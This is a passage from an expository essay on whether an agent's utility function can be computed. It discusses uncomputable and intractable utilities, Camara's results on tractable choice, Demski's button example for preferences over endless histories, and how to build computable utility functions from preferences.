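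Changing the scale doesn't help either. Any other utility function for the same preferences multiplies the three utilities by a positive number and adds a constant. If the three new utilities were all computable, p would be too, because it equals the difference between Bangkok's and Amsterdam's utilities divided by the difference between Cardiff's and Amsterdam's, and arithmetic on computable numbers gives computable numbers. Every utility function for her preferences therefore has at least one uncomputable value, though not always the same one. With Amsterdam at 0 and Bangkok at 1, for instance, Cardiff's utility is 1/p, which is uncomputable. An agent with only two outcomes can always use 0 and 1, or 0 for both if she is indifferent, so the problem first arises with three.

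### Computable utilities without a test for indifference

An agent can run into difficulties even if all her utilities are computable. Suppose there is a box for every program. A box has a utility of 1/2ᵗ if its program halts at step t, and 0 if the program never halts. To approximate a box's utility to within 1/1,000, we can run its program for ten steps. If it has halted, we know the utility exactly. If not, the utility is at most 1/2,048, so 0 is close enough. The same method works for any box and any precision, so the utility function on boxes is computable.

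If the agent must choose between one of these boxes and an empty box with a utility of 0, she is indifferent exactly when the program for that box never halts. A program that could detect her indifference in every case would therefore solve the halting problem. Better approximations do not remove the difficulty, because if a program is still running after a million steps, the utility of its box is extremely small but may not be 0.

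In general, no program can decide whether two computable real numbers are equal. According to Avigad and Brattka, Borel noticed this informally before Rice proved it in the 1950s. If two numbers are known to differ, a program can find the larger one by approximating both more and more closely until their margins of error no longer overlap. If the numbers are equal, the margins always overlap, so this procedure never finishes.

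A similar test appears in *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), which proves the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its definition of expected utility includes only outcomes whose probability is not 0, and no program can decide whether a computable real number is 0 in every case. The definition is also labeled "noncomputable", which means that Lean will not produce a runnable program from it. The label does not prove that no such program exists. With finitely many outcomes, a program that can approximate every probability and utility can also approximate the expected utility without testing for zeros, because an outcome with probability 0 adds nothing to the sum.

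Prasad (2023), in *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint*, builds this difficulty into the theory of preference by letting an agent assert a preference only if some observation or calculation could confirm it. Being unable to compare two lotteries is then different from being indifferent between them. Suppose one lottery is worth 1 and another is worth x, and the agent can learn only that x lies in shorter and shorter intervals. If x is 1, she will never confirm that either lottery is better or that they are equally good. Prasad shows that the classical expected utility theorem fails under these rules. A utility function does exist if we also assume that the agent can assert at the outset either that some lottery is better than another or that she is indifferent between all of them.

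### Comparing up to a tolerance

The usual remedy is to compare utilities only to within a chosen tolerance, such as 0.01. A program approximates the two utilities to within 0.0025 each and subtracts the second from the first, which gives their difference to within 0.005. If the result is above 0.005, the first option is better. If it is below −0.005, the second is better. Otherwise the true difference is at most 0.01, and the program reports that the options are close. The program always stops, and its report is always correct. When two options are reported as close, the agent can take either and lose at most 0.01.

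Unlike indifference, closeness is not transitive. The program may report that A is close to B and B is close to C, even though A is clearly better than C. An agent who always accepts a swap for something close could lose almost 0.01 each time, and a hundred swaps could take her from nearly the best outcome to nearly the worst. If she halves the tolerance after every swap, her total loss stays below 0.02 however many swaps she makes.

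Alternatively, she can have the program print one fraction close to each outcome's utility and use those fractions as her utilities. A program can always check whether two fractions are equal, so her new ranking of outcomes is complete and transitive, and she can test whether she is indifferent between any two outcomes. If each fraction is within 0.005 of the true utility, the expected utility of every lottery is also within 0.005 of its true value. However, she may now rank one of two equally good outcomes above the other, or treat two slightly different outcomes as equal.

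If an agent has finitely many outcomes, fractions can also replace its uncomputable utilities to within any fixed tolerance. The traveller could give Bangkok a utility of 0.008 and be wrong by less than 0.001, although no program can compute a close enough fraction for every tolerance. With infinitely many outcomes, there may be no program that computes close enough fractions for even one fixed tolerance. For example, no program can approximate to within 1/4 the utilities of the agent who values programs at 1 if they halt and at 0 if they run forever.

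## Uncomputable, intractable, unknown, unobservable and undefinable

Uncomputability is only one of the reasons an agent may be unable to get at her own utilities. Five conditions are easy to confuse:

- A utility function is uncomputable if no program gives its value for every input and to every requested precision, however much time and memory the program uses.
- A utility function is intractable if programs can compute it, but they all need more time or memory than the agent could have.
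- A utility is unknown if it depends on a single fact that nobody has worked out.
- A utility is unobservable if it depends on a fact about the world that no measurement can reach.
- A utility is undefinable if no description picks out its value.

Uncomputability and intractability concern methods that must cover many cases or many degrees of precision. A single yes-or-no fact can be unknown or unobservable, but not uncomputable.

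### Facts that nobody has worked out

Geroch and Hartle (2018), in *Computability and Physical Theories*, illustrate the difference with Fermat's conjecture, which states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Nobody had proved the conjecture when they wrote the paper in 1986, so the value of a bet on it was unknown. It was still computable, for the same reason as the value of a bet on Antihydra.

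They then considered whether there is a program that takes any n from 3 upwards and correctly outputs whether the equation has a solution for that n. Trying one set of numbers after another is not enough, because the search never ends if there is no solution. In 1986 nobody knew whether a suitable program existed. Andrew Wiles's proof of the conjecture in the 1990s showed that one does, since a program that always prints "no" is correct. The function was computable before anyone knew it was, so whether a function is computable can be unknown.

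### Computable values that nobody will obtain

Chess has an exact value that a program could find in principle. Under tournament rules every game must end, because it is a draw once each side has made 75 moves without a capture or a pawn move. A program could therefore start from every possible final position and work backwards. A position is winning for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. Eventually the program would label the opening position as a win for White, a win for Black or a draw.

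Checking every possible line of play in chess would take far too long. If players always had 30 moves to choose from, there would be about 3.5 × 10²⁹ ways to play the first ten moves on each side. A machine that checked a trillion of these every second would need 11 billion years. Programs can skip many lines of play, but nobody has found a way to skip enough of them to make the search practical.

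Strictly speaking, the opening position is a single case, and a program that just prints "draw" may well be right, though a player would have no proof that it was. The value is unknown, and every known method for finding it is intractable. The bet on Antihydra is different because nobody has a method that is sure to settle it, even with unlimited time.

Chess may yet turn out to have a shortcut, but *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem in Logic*, by Stockmeyer and Meyer, proves that one problem in logic has none. The problem is to decide whether sentences are true in a certain language about whole numbers and finite sets of them. A program can decide every sentence in the language, but Stockmeyer and Meyer showed in 1974 that a circuit able to decide all sentences of up to 610 symbols must contain more than 10¹²⁵ gates, the basic components that turn two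 bits into one. They calculated that the known universe has room for at most 10¹²⁵ protons. A circuit that only has to be right with probability at least 2/3 still needs that many gates once the sentences reach 614 symbols.

An agent might value a world at 1 if the sentence written in it is true and at 0 otherwise. This agent therefore has a computable utility function that no circuit in the known universe could evaluate for every sentence of 610 symbols. A smaller machine that reused its parts would have to run correspondingly longer.

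### Uncomputable values that anyone can read off

Conversely, an agent may easily obtain values that no program computes. Suppose someone flips a fair coin every day forever, and an agent wins £1 each time it lands heads. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the flips give the binary digits of a number picked at random between 0 and 1, which is uncomputable with probability 1.

Even so, the agent learns each day's winnings by looking at the coin, so she does not need a program that prints the whole record. She cannot know tomorrow's flip today because the flips are random and she has only past ones to go on. If the record happened to be computable, she would still be guessing, because she would not know which program prints it.

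In *Does the Utility Function Halt?*, one participant argued that a utility function must be computable because we can find it by putting the agent into various universes and seeing what happens. Another comment reads: "Empirically determinable and computable are not the same thing." Its example is the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that measures the strength of electromagnetic forces. If the digits of this constant encoded the halting problem, physicists could find answers by measuring it ever more precisely, although no program could calculate all the digits.

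The example is sound, but physicists would have trouble recognising that the digits encoded which programs halt. Running the programs would confirm only the digits that stood for "halts", and physicists' instruments could measure only finitely many digits.

Geroch and Hartle examine the opposite case, in which a physical theory predicts that some measurement will yield an uncomputable number. The prediction is definite, and physicists could test it to any accuracy, but not mechanically, because each new level of accuracy might require a new idea about how to calculate the prediction. Geroch and Hartle argue that the familiar theories of physics predict only computable numbers, but they suspect that some approaches to quantum gravity predict uncomputable ones.

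Cosmologists think that space is expanding so fast that light leaving some distant galaxies today will never reach us. Someone might care whether one of those galaxies contains life today. The answer is computable, like the answer to any single yes-or-no question, but we will never be able to observe it, and more computing time would not help. Evidence from nearer galaxies may still support a probability, which is all they need in place of the answer to calculate an expected utility.

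### Values that no description picks out

A description can define a number without giving a way to calculate it. Once we fix the order of the programs, we can define tau as the number whose binary digits record which programs halt, but tau is uncomputable.

A description can also make a number look harder to compute than it is. Geroch and Hartle define a number M by going through the list of programs and, whenever the nth program halts, adding 1/3ⁿ divided by the number of steps it takes. M is computable, even though no program can find all those step counts. To find M to within 1/100, it is enough to run the first ten programs for 1,000 steps each, because any that are still running and all the later programs would together add too little to matter. The same method works for any other precision.

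Every computable number is definable, because a program that approximates it also describes it. Undefinable numbers are therefore uncomputable. They exist for any precise language, such as that of arithmetic, because one can list all its finite descriptions but not all the real numbers. A number picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1 is undefinable in the language of arithmetic with probability 1, and so is the endless record of coin flips. A richer language can describe some of the numbers that arithmetic misses. Nobody can give an example of a number that is undefinable in every language, since that would mean describing it.

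If the traveller's utility for Bangkok were undefinable in her language, she could not state it exactly, but she could state a fraction as close to it as she liked.

Richter and Wong, in *Computability, Definability, and Bounded Rationality*, ask which classical theorems of economics still hold if people can use only the numbers and preferences they can compute, or only those they can define. Many hold under either restriction, including those that represent preferences by utilities. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which supply matches demand in every market. The theorem that one exists still holds if people are limited to what they can define, but not if they are limited to what they can compute.

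### The lookup table

One argument concludes that uncomputability cannot matter to any real agent. She will face only finitely many situations and needs utilities only to a fixed number of decimal places, so a program could look up the rounded utility of each situation in a finite table. On these assumptions, every utility function is computable. This includes the function that assigns 1 to programs that halt and 0 to programs that run forever, provided the agent will never meet a program longer than a million digits.

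This argument is correct, but if every function counts as computable, computability is useless as a guide to what is feasible. If an agent's utilities depend on 300 yes-or-no features of a situation, her table needs about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows, which is more than anyone could store. Stockmeyer and Meyer faced the same difficulty, since a device with all the answers built in can solve any finite problem in the time it takes to read the question. They therefore measured the size of the device as well as its speed.

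One could reply that results about infinitely many cases are still informative about general methods. Geroch and Hartle imagine an employee whose job is to determine whether the programs her employer sends her will halt. She keeps finding clever solutions that each work for a while, but the halting theorem implies that the job will never become routine.

The proof of the theorem also applies to finite tables. In it, a programmer turns any supposed halting decider into a program q that the decider gets wrong, by adding a fixed amount of text, say 1,000 digits. A decider that is right about every program of up to a million digits must therefore be longer than 999,000 digits. Otherwise q would have at most a million digits, and the decider would be wrong about it. The same argument works for any length limit, so covering ever longer programs takes ever longer deciders.

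Neither of the two obvious designs for such a decider is practical. A complete table would have more than 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ rows. The other design stores only how many programs halt, which is the shortcut that works for tau. That number would have only about a million digits, but the decider would take unimaginably long to finish.

The reply therefore works for anyone who wants a single method for whatever cases may come up. It does not show how well a particular agent will do on the cases she actually meets, which may all be easy even if the general problem is uncomputable. For example, if a programming language's only instructions are "input", "print" and "halt", one can tell whether a program halts by checking it for a "halt". Conversely, a computable problem can be impossible to solve in practice for sentences of 610 symbols.

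### Utility functions that an agent can maximise in time

In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) asks which utility functions an agent could maximise in a reasonable amount of time. The agent makes many decisions at once, like a shopper in a large supermarket or an investor with many assets. She can make each decision independently, but her utility may depend on how the results combine. Fifty decisions with two options each take only a page to describe but allow about 10¹⁵ combinations.

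Camara calls a way of choosing tractable if a program can carry it out in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the description, such as its square or cube. Checking every combination takes far longer, because each extra decision at least doubles the work.

In one of Camara's examples, an agent can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils, so her utility is 1 if she gets any fruit and 0 if she gets none. She chooses whether to receive an apple if a coin lands heads or if it lands tails, and makes the same choice for an orange on the same flip. Choosing heads for one fruit and tails for the other guarantees her a piece of fruit, while choosing the same side for both gives her only an even chance of getting any. If she considers each fruit separately, she sees no difference between heads and tails and may choose the same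 side for both.

With more fruits and more possible chance events, this becomes a famously hard problem. Suppose a committee must answer many yes-or-no questions, and each member has two requests about the answers and is content if at least one is met. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding the answers that content the most members. We can turn any such problem into a choice about fruit:

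1. Let each question correspond to one kind of fruit, with a "yes" ticket and a "no" ticket.
2. Draw a committee member at random.
3. Let a ticket pay out a piece of fruit if its answer meets one of that member's requests.

The agent gets some fruit exactly when the member drawn is content, so her expected utility equals the proportion of content members. If she could always choose the best tickets quickly, she could also solve the committee's problem quickly.

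That would refute P ≠ NP, the conjecture that for some problems a program can check a solution in polynomial time but no program can find one in polynomial time. Nobody has proved it, but Camara cites a 2018 poll in which 88 per cent of theoretical computer scientists said they believed it.

The agent's utility function is trivial to compute, since she only has to check whether she has any fruit, but finding the best combination of tickets is hard. A utility function can therefore be easy to evaluate for every outcome and still be intractable to maximise.

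Camara's first theorem covers utility functions that treat all decisions alike, as when an investor does not care which asset her income comes from. If P ≠ NP, she can maximise expected utility in polynomial time only if her utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each decision. She can then consider each decision on its own, which economists call narrow bracketing. An investor who cares only about her total income must therefore be risk-neutral or sometimes fail to maximise her expected utility.

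If the decisions differ in kind, she can allow for some connections between them. Someone deciding where to live might plan what clothes to buy for each possible city and then compare the cities. Camara shows that choice remains tractable if there are few enough such connections and that, assuming a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP, it is otherwise intractable.

### What the agent must give up

Camara proves that, for many goals that do not split up in this way, no tractable way of choosing can both satisfy the expected utility axioms and guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible result regardless of the number of decisions. The proof again assumes a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP.

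The proof relies on menus like this one. An investor values her total income at its square root, so £100 is worth only ten times as much to her as £1. She must choose between two versions of each of 10,000 assets, whose payoffs depend on which of 10,002 numbered balls is drawn. The "spread" version pays £1 if one particular ball is drawn, and that ball is different for each asset. The "bunched" version of every asset pays £1 if either of the last two balls is drawn.

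| How she chooses | What she holds | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each asset on its own | 10,000 bunched | About 0.02 |
| Takes account of the assets already chosen | 1 bunched, 9,999 spread | About 0.9999 |

Each bunched version looks better when judged on its own, because it is twice as likely to pay. But if she takes them all, she has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting £10,000 and otherwise gets nothing.

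In the second row, the agent uses a greedy algorithm. She goes through the assets in order, taking account of her earlier choices but assuming that all later assets will pay nothing. She takes the bunched version of the first asset. After that, a second pound on either of the last two balls would add only 0.41 to her utility on that ball, while a first pound on a new ball adds 1, so she takes the spread version every time. Here this gives the best possible result. Camara proves that the method achieves at least half of the best expected value if the agent's goal has diminishing returns, never falls as the payoffs rise, and is easy to compute. However, her choices violate the continuity axiom, so no utility function represents them.

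She could instead satisfy the axioms and get the best result by checking every combination, but only if she had unlimited time. For a goal like hers, choosing quickly means either breaking the axioms or risking almost everything she could have gained.

In *Tractable Choice*, a 2023 summary, Camara replies to two objections. The first is that people are not Turing machines. Camara answers that the results require only that people cannot quickly solve problems that are thought to be fundamentally hard. The second is that the theory judges a method by its worst case. A method might take a minute on 99 per cent of menus and a year on the rest, and a sensible person would stop after a minute if it hadn't finished and pick something adequate. This is tractable, and Camara agrees that it may be reasonable, but it is not rational by the standard definition, which requires the best choice every time.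 Camara therefore sees the objection as a reason to change the definition of rationality.

The theorems concern only how running time grows with the number of decisions, so they do not apply to a single menu, for which a program could store the answer. Ten decisions with two options each allow only 1,024 combinations, which a computer can check immediately. Conversely, a polynomial-time method may still be too slow to use. In 2026, Camara's website listed the paper as a working paper with a revise-and-resubmit request from the *Journal of Political Economy*.

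### Why tractability is the limit that matters in practice

Real agents face finitely many situations and can manage with rounded utilities, so some program would make all their choices correctly. They fall short because they cannot find that program, or because it is too large to store or too slow to run in time. Uncomputability rules out a single method that works in every possible case, but people usually run out of time to decide long before that limit matters.

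Some evidence suggests that people's choices reflect such limits. In the experiments in *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), 74 per cent of subjects were best described as making each decision separately (narrow bracketing), and 13 per cent as considering their decisions together. This fits Camara's theory but does not confirm it, since people may bracket a few simple decisions out of habit or inattention. Bossaerts (2026) reports more direct evidence in *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty*. People's performance and effort appear to vary with how hard an instance of a problem is according to complexity theory. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite intractability as a reason to doubt that rational choice theory describes human behaviour, and warn against relying on the theory when AI systems infer what people want.

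The remedy depends on which condition the agent faces, and more than one may apply at once.

| Condition | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | Could one program, with unlimited time and memory, give the right value for every case and every precision? | None that covers everything. Proof, observation or approximation may be enough for particular cases. |
| Intractable | Could a program finish with the time and memory the agent has? | More time if the problem is small enough, and otherwise approximation. |
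| Unknown | Has anyone worked out the fact? | More time to work it out or more evidence, and a probability in the meantime. |
| Unobservable | Could any measurement reveal the fact? | None for the fact itself. Indirect evidence may support a probability. |
| Undefinable | Does any description in the agent's language pick out the value? | None for the exact value in that language. A fraction can approximate it as closely as she likes. |

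## Utility functions on endless histories

Demski's essay considers agents who assign value to whole worlds, which he represents as endless strings of 0s and 1s. A program that evaluates a world must stop after reading only a finite beginning of the string. This makes some very simple utility functions uncomputable, including one that takes only two values and doesn't involve any question about programs.

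### What the beginning of a string can settle

Demski calls a utility function on endless strings computable if a single program, given any string and any tolerance, can read finitely many of the string's bits, print a fraction within that tolerance of the string's utility, and stop. The program must work for every string, including those that no program could generate, such as a typical endless record of coin flips.

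An equivalent definition, from de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), requires a program that takes any beginning of a string and prints a lower and an upper bound on the utility of every string that starts that way. As the beginning gets longer, both bounds must approach the true utility. Once the gap between them is smaller than the tolerance, the program can print either bound and stop.

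Suppose a string records an agent's good days as 1s and her bad days as 0s. Her utility is 1/2 if the first day is good, plus 1/4 if the second is, plus 1/8 if the third is, and so on. If her first week goes 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, it contributes 89/128, or about 0.695. All the later days together can add at most 1/128, or about 0.008, so any first week fixes her utility to within 0.01. A more patient agent needs a longer record. If each day counts for 1 per cent less than the day before and the weights add up to 1, it takes 459 days to reach the same precision.

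In Demski's main example, an agent has a button and unlimited days on which to press it. Her utility is 10 if she ever presses it and −10 if she never does. The string has a 1 for each day she presses the button and a 0 for every other day, so it is all 0s if she never presses it.

Suppose a program could approximate this utility function to within 5. Given the all-zero string, it must print a number between −15 and −5 and stop. By then it has read N bits, all 0s. If the same program is given a string in which the first press comes on day N + 1, it reads the same N bits and prints the same number. But the utility of this string is 10, so the program should have printed a number between 5 and 15.

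So no program can approximate the function to within 5, and the same argument rules out every tolerance below 10. A tolerance of 10 is trivial to meet, because the program can always print 0. After any number of 0s, the lower bound is still −10 and the upper bound is still 10.

The reasoning applies to any computable utility function. Suppose a program computes a string's utility to within some tolerance and reads N bits before it stops. It gives the same answer for every string that starts with those N bits. The utilities of these strings are all within the tolerance of that answer, so any two differ by at most twice the tolerance. A computable utility function must therefore be continuous, which means that for every string and every margin, there is a point in the future after which changes to the string alter its utility by no more than that margin.

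This kind of continuity differs from the von Neumann-Morgenstern continuity axiom, which concerns mixtures of lotteries. The agent with the button satisfies all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms if it ranks lotteries over histories by expected utility. The axioms don't require similar histories to have similar utilities.

A program can still guess about the button and eventually be right. It prints −10, then changes its guess to 10 if it reads a 1. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call a function lower semicomputable if a program can approach its values from below in this way.

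Even this weaker method fails, as it did for Turing's circle-free problem, if an agent wants to press the button on infinitely many days. An opponent who chooses the bits can supply 0s until the program guesses "finitely many", then 1s until it guesses "infinitely many", and so on. The program's guesses then either never settle or settle on the wrong answer.

### Missing information and missing computing power

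An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer in general. A program that could ask an oracle whether any given program halts would do no better with the button, because the oracle's answers are the same whatever the unread bits are. The program would still stop after N zeros and give the wrong answer when the first press came on day N + 1. The same is true of any oracle whose answers do not depend on the string, because it adds computing power but no information about the string.

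The difficulty changes if the program receives the text of another program that prints the string. That text determines every bit, but the first program must still work out whether the other ever prints a 1. A general method for doing this would solve the halting problem, because we can change any program so that it prints a 0 after each step and, if it would have stopped, a 1 and then 0s forever.

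A halting oracle removes this second obstacle. Given any program that prints a history, we can write a new program that runs it and stops at the first 1, then ask the oracle whether the new program halts.

A utility function on strings can also be continuous but uncomputable. Take the agent who values good days, and list all the programs in order. Let a good day n be worth 1/2ⁿ if the nth program halts and 0 if it runs forever. The days after day n add at most 1/2ⁿ in total, so the function is continuous. But a string whose only 1 is on day n has a utility of 1/2ⁿ if the nth program halts and 0 otherwise, so a program that computed this utility for every n would solve the halting problem. If every day is good, the utility is tau, the uncomputable number whose binary digits record which programs halt. The strings contain all the information needed about the days, and a halting oracle would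 make the function computable.

### One bound for every history

In the first example, seven days are enough for every string. Computability alone guarantees that such a common bound exists. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee (2026) explain the reason in a different setting in *Decisions over Sequences*. They study a person who meets an endless sequence of alternatives, such as job offers or film recommendations, and has to decide when to stop looking. With a stopping rule, the person decides after finitely many alternatives on every possible sequence, and no later alternative would change the decision.

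For example, someone hears recommendations for three films and watches the first one to be recommended three times. She may still be undecided after six recommendations, two for each film, but she will always have chosen by the seventh. By the Reduction Lemma, every stopping rule has a common bound like this if there are finitely many alternatives and every sequence of them is possible.

To see why, suppose that a stopping rule has no common bound. Then we can list infinitely many sequences on which it stops later and later, and use them to build a new one:

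1. Since there are finitely many alternatives, infinitely many sequences on the list have the same first alternative. Keep only those.
2. Infinitely many of the remaining sequences also have the same second alternative. Keep only those, and continue in the same way with the third alternative, the fourth, and so on.
3. The alternatives chosen at each stage form a new endless sequence.

The rule must stop on the new sequence, say after k alternatives. Infinitely many sequences on the original list begin with the same k alternatives, so the rule also stops on each of them after k alternatives. This contradicts the assumption that it stops later and later on those sequences.

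Bhardwaj and Chatterjee also describe a rule that may never stop. A person chooses her favourite alternative if it ever turns up and otherwise takes the first one she saw. If the favourite never appears, she waits forever, because it might always come next. They conclude that no computable rule always picks the best alternative in an endless sequence. The button example has the same structure, with a press in place of the favourite.

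For any fixed tolerance, a program that approximates a utility function on strings follows a stopping rule whose alternatives are the bits 0 and 1 and whose decision is the fraction the program prints. By the lemma, there is a number H such that the program never reads more than H bits. The utility function therefore fits, to that tolerance, into a table with 2ᴴ rows, one for each possible sequence of the first H bits. The table for the first example has 128 rows. The earlier argument for lookup tables needed the assumption that an agent faces only finitely many situations, but here the table follows from computability.

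Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, point out that a program can also compute a suitable H. It can run the approximating program on all beginnings of length 1, then on all those of length 2, and so on, until it reaches a length at which the approximating program stops on every beginning without needing to read another bit. The lemma guarantees that this search ends.

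The lemma applies to every continuous utility function, whether or not a program computes it. Each such function has a finite table for every tolerance, and a program could compute the function with an oracle that stored all the tables. Without an oracle, a program may not be able to calculate even how long the beginnings must be. For example, suppose that day t, if good, adds 1/2ⁿ to the utility for every n such that the nth program halts at step t. This utility function is continuous, but approximating it more closely requires reading far enough to cover the halting times of more programs, and no program can calculate how far that is in general.

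A finite table has a largest and a smallest entry, so a computable utility function on endless strings of 0s and 1s has a largest and a smallest value too. The lemma does not apply if infinitely many perceptions are possible each day, as de Blanc allows. An agent's utility could then be the first number she sees, which is computable but has no upper limit. He proves that if such an agent gives some probability to every computable environment, and a program can calculate lower bounds on those probabilities, then her expected utility is infinite or undefined for every policy. The simplest remedy he suggests is a bounded utility function.

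The lemma also fails if some sequences are impossible. If the favourite alternative is sure to appear eventually, a person who waits for it will always stop, but there is no limit on how long she may have to wait.

### Describing the worlds differently

The argument about the button describes each world with one bit per day. Perhaps a better description would make the utility function computable. The simplest proposal is that the agent cares about only two outcomes, "pressed" and "never pressed", so a table with two rows is enough to specify the utility function.

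This is correct about outcomes, but it leaves out the function that maps each history to its outcome. That function is uncomputable, for the same reason as before. Demski objected that two worlds are also too few to represent what the agent sees, since each day she learns only whether she has pressed the button that day. He extended the example to an agent who also cares a little about how good each day is, though never enough to outweigh the button. Two outcomes cannot represent her preferences. Two outcomes may be enough for someone who needs only a probability that she will press the button, but that probability is not a utility function on histories.

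Demski also considered a description that starts with an extra bit, which is 1 if the agent ever presses the button and 0 if she never does. The daily record follows a leading 1. After a leading 0 there is nothing left to record, so a reader can ignore the remaining bits. A program now needs only the first bit to find the utility. However, one string, a 1 followed by endless 0s, is invalid because its first bit means that she presses the button at some point, but its daily record contains no press. No program can recognise this string by reading it, because however many 0s it has read, a later bit could still be 1.

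He challenged his critics to find a description that makes the utility computable, covers every world and has no invalid strings. Such descriptions exist, but they have to give up something else. They cannot also let a program work out what happened on each day from finitely many bits. Suppose one did, and consider this procedure for reading it:

1. Approximate the utility to within 5. If this shows that the agent never presses the button, stop.
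2. Otherwise, work out what happened on day 1, day 2 and so on, and stop at the first press.

Every string describes a world, so the procedure stops on every string. By the Reduction Lemma, there is a limit on how many bits it reads. It can therefore give only finitely many answers for the day of the first press, so there is a latest one. But then a world where the agent first presses the button a day later has no description, which contradicts the assumption.

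We can meet Demski's challenge by letting the invalid string in his description stand for the world in which the agent presses the button on day 1 only. Every string now describes a world and every world has a description. But this moves the discontinuity from the utility to the daily record, because a program that reads a 1 followed by many 0s can no longer determine whether she pressed the button on day 1. She did if the 0s continue forever, and she didn't if another 1 eventually appears.

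The table compares this description with three others. In the last one, the button stops working after 1,000 days, so a reader can ignore all later bits.

| Description | Utility is computable | Every string is valid | Covers every world | A program can find each day's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bit per day | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extra bit, then the daily record | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
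| The same, with the invalid string reassigned | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| One bit per day for 1,000 days | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

An oracle would not change this result, because the lemma limits what any rule can settle from finitely many bits. The second description sacrifices only one string, but it does not give the agent a way around the result, because she cannot read the extra bit in advance. She lives through the days in order, so she sees the first description.

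### Whether to allow discontinuous preferences

Discontinuous preferences look most reasonable when someone cares whether a thing happens but not when. A person might want humanity never to die out, or might want someone to clear a wrongly convicted friend's name eventually and think it equally good whether that takes ten years or ten thousand. If there is no last day, a utility function that represents such a preference is discontinuous. Demski wants decision theory to allow these preferences because they are coherent and people may actually have them.

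One alternative is to replace the preference with a continuous approximation. The agent with the button could have a utility of −10 + 20 × 0.999ⁿ if she first presses it on day n, and −10 if she never does. A press on day 1 is then worth 9.98, a press on day 693 about 0, and a press on day 10,000 about −9.999. This function is computable, but it treats a very late press as almost as bad as none. A discount factor closer to 1 delays this problem but does not remove it. Yang and colleagues describe several methods in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, that approximate open-ended goals in a similar way. The approximation matches the original goal only in a limit that the discount factors never reach in practice.

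Some researchers reject discontinuous preferences because they can leave an agent without a best plan. Suppose her utility is 10 − 1/n if she first presses the button on day n, and −10 if she never does. Pressing it on any given day is slightly worse than pressing it a day later, but waiting forever is the worst plan. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy always exists for continuous utility functions in their generalisation of AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all computable environments. Some discontinuous preferences also allow a best plan, as in Demski's original example, where no plan is better than pressing the button today.

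Learning is another reason for caution. Yang and colleagues prove that if a goal is computable, a learner can calculate in advance how much effort will be enough to find a nearly best policy with high probability. In earlier work they proved that this is impossible for some goals that involve "eventually" or "always" with no time limit. Suppose the button is behind a locked door, and each attempt to open it has either a one-in-a-billion chance of success or no chance at all. A thousand failed attempts would barely help a learner tell which is true. The two cases are almost equally bad for an agent who discounts the future steeply. But an agent who cares only about pressing the button eventually will succeed with probability 1 in the first case if it keeps trying, and has no chance in the second.

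These are good reasons for a designer who has a choice to give a learning agent continuous goals. They are weaker objections to a person who already cares whether something happens but not when, because her goal stays the same even if it is hard to learn how to achieve it.

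## Whether computable preferences have a computable utility function

Decision theorists usually derive an agent's utilities from her preferences. Whether a program can compute a utility function for her depends on what a program can determine about those preferences. It is often enough that a program can confirm every strict preference, even if it can never confirm that she is indifferent between two options.

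### Placing outcomes one at a time

Suppose one program can list all the outcomes an agent cares about, perhaps endlessly, and another can take any two of them and report which she prefers or that she is indifferent. A third program can then compute a utility function for her ranking by going through the list and giving each outcome a fraction:

1. The first outcome gets 1/2.
2. If she is indifferent between a new outcome and an earlier one, both get the same fraction.
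3. If the new outcome is better than all the earlier ones, it gets the fraction halfway between the highest so far and 1. If it is worse than all of them, it gets the fraction halfway between 0 and the lowest.
4. Otherwise, it gets the fraction halfway between those of its two nearest neighbours in her ranking.

Here is the result for four dishes:

| Dish | The agent's judgment | Utility |
|---|---|---|
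| Soup | First on the list | 1/2 |
| Curry | Better than soup | 3/4 |
| Salad | Better than soup, worse than curry | 5/8 |
| Pizza | As good as curry | 3/4 |

A fifth dish that she liked less than soup would get 1/4. The program never has to revise a fraction, because there is always another one between any two. To find the utility of the thousandth outcome, it assigns fractions to the first thousand. Listing the outcomes in a different order would give different fractions but the same ranking.

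So if every utility function for such a ranking is uncomputable, no program can make all the agent's comparisons. For example, a program can list Bangkok and all the lotteries between Cardiff and Amsterdam whose probabilities are fractions, but if the traveller's utility for Bangkok is uncomputable, no program can decide every choice among them.

Preferences can have a computable utility function without being computable themselves. Suppose each box has a program, and is worth 1/2ᵗ if the program halts at step t and 0 if it never halts. The boxes' utility function is computable, but no program can make every comparison between them, because it would have to detect when two boxes are equally good.

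### Preferences without a test for indifference

Suppose instead that a program can confirm every strict preference but runs forever when the agent is indifferent. The procedure above would then run forever at the first tie. It works if it is modified to give each outcome a short interval of possible utilities instead of a fraction.

The new program considers larger and larger batches of outcomes. It collects confirmed preferences until they sort the batch into levels, with a confirmed preference between any two outcomes on different levels. This always happens eventually because the batch is finite and her true ranking sorts it in this way. Outcomes on the same level share an interval, and the program leaves gaps between intervals for later outcomes. If it then confirms a preference between two outcomes on the same level, it splits their interval into smaller, separate ones.

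The intervals keep shrinking, so they approximate a utility for every outcome. Equally good outcomes always share an interval, so they have equal utilities, although the program never reports that they are tied.

Conversely, a program that computes a utility function can confirm any strict preference by approximating the utilities of the two outcomes closely enough. So if a program can list the outcomes, a ranking has a computable utility function exactly when a program can confirm every strict preference.

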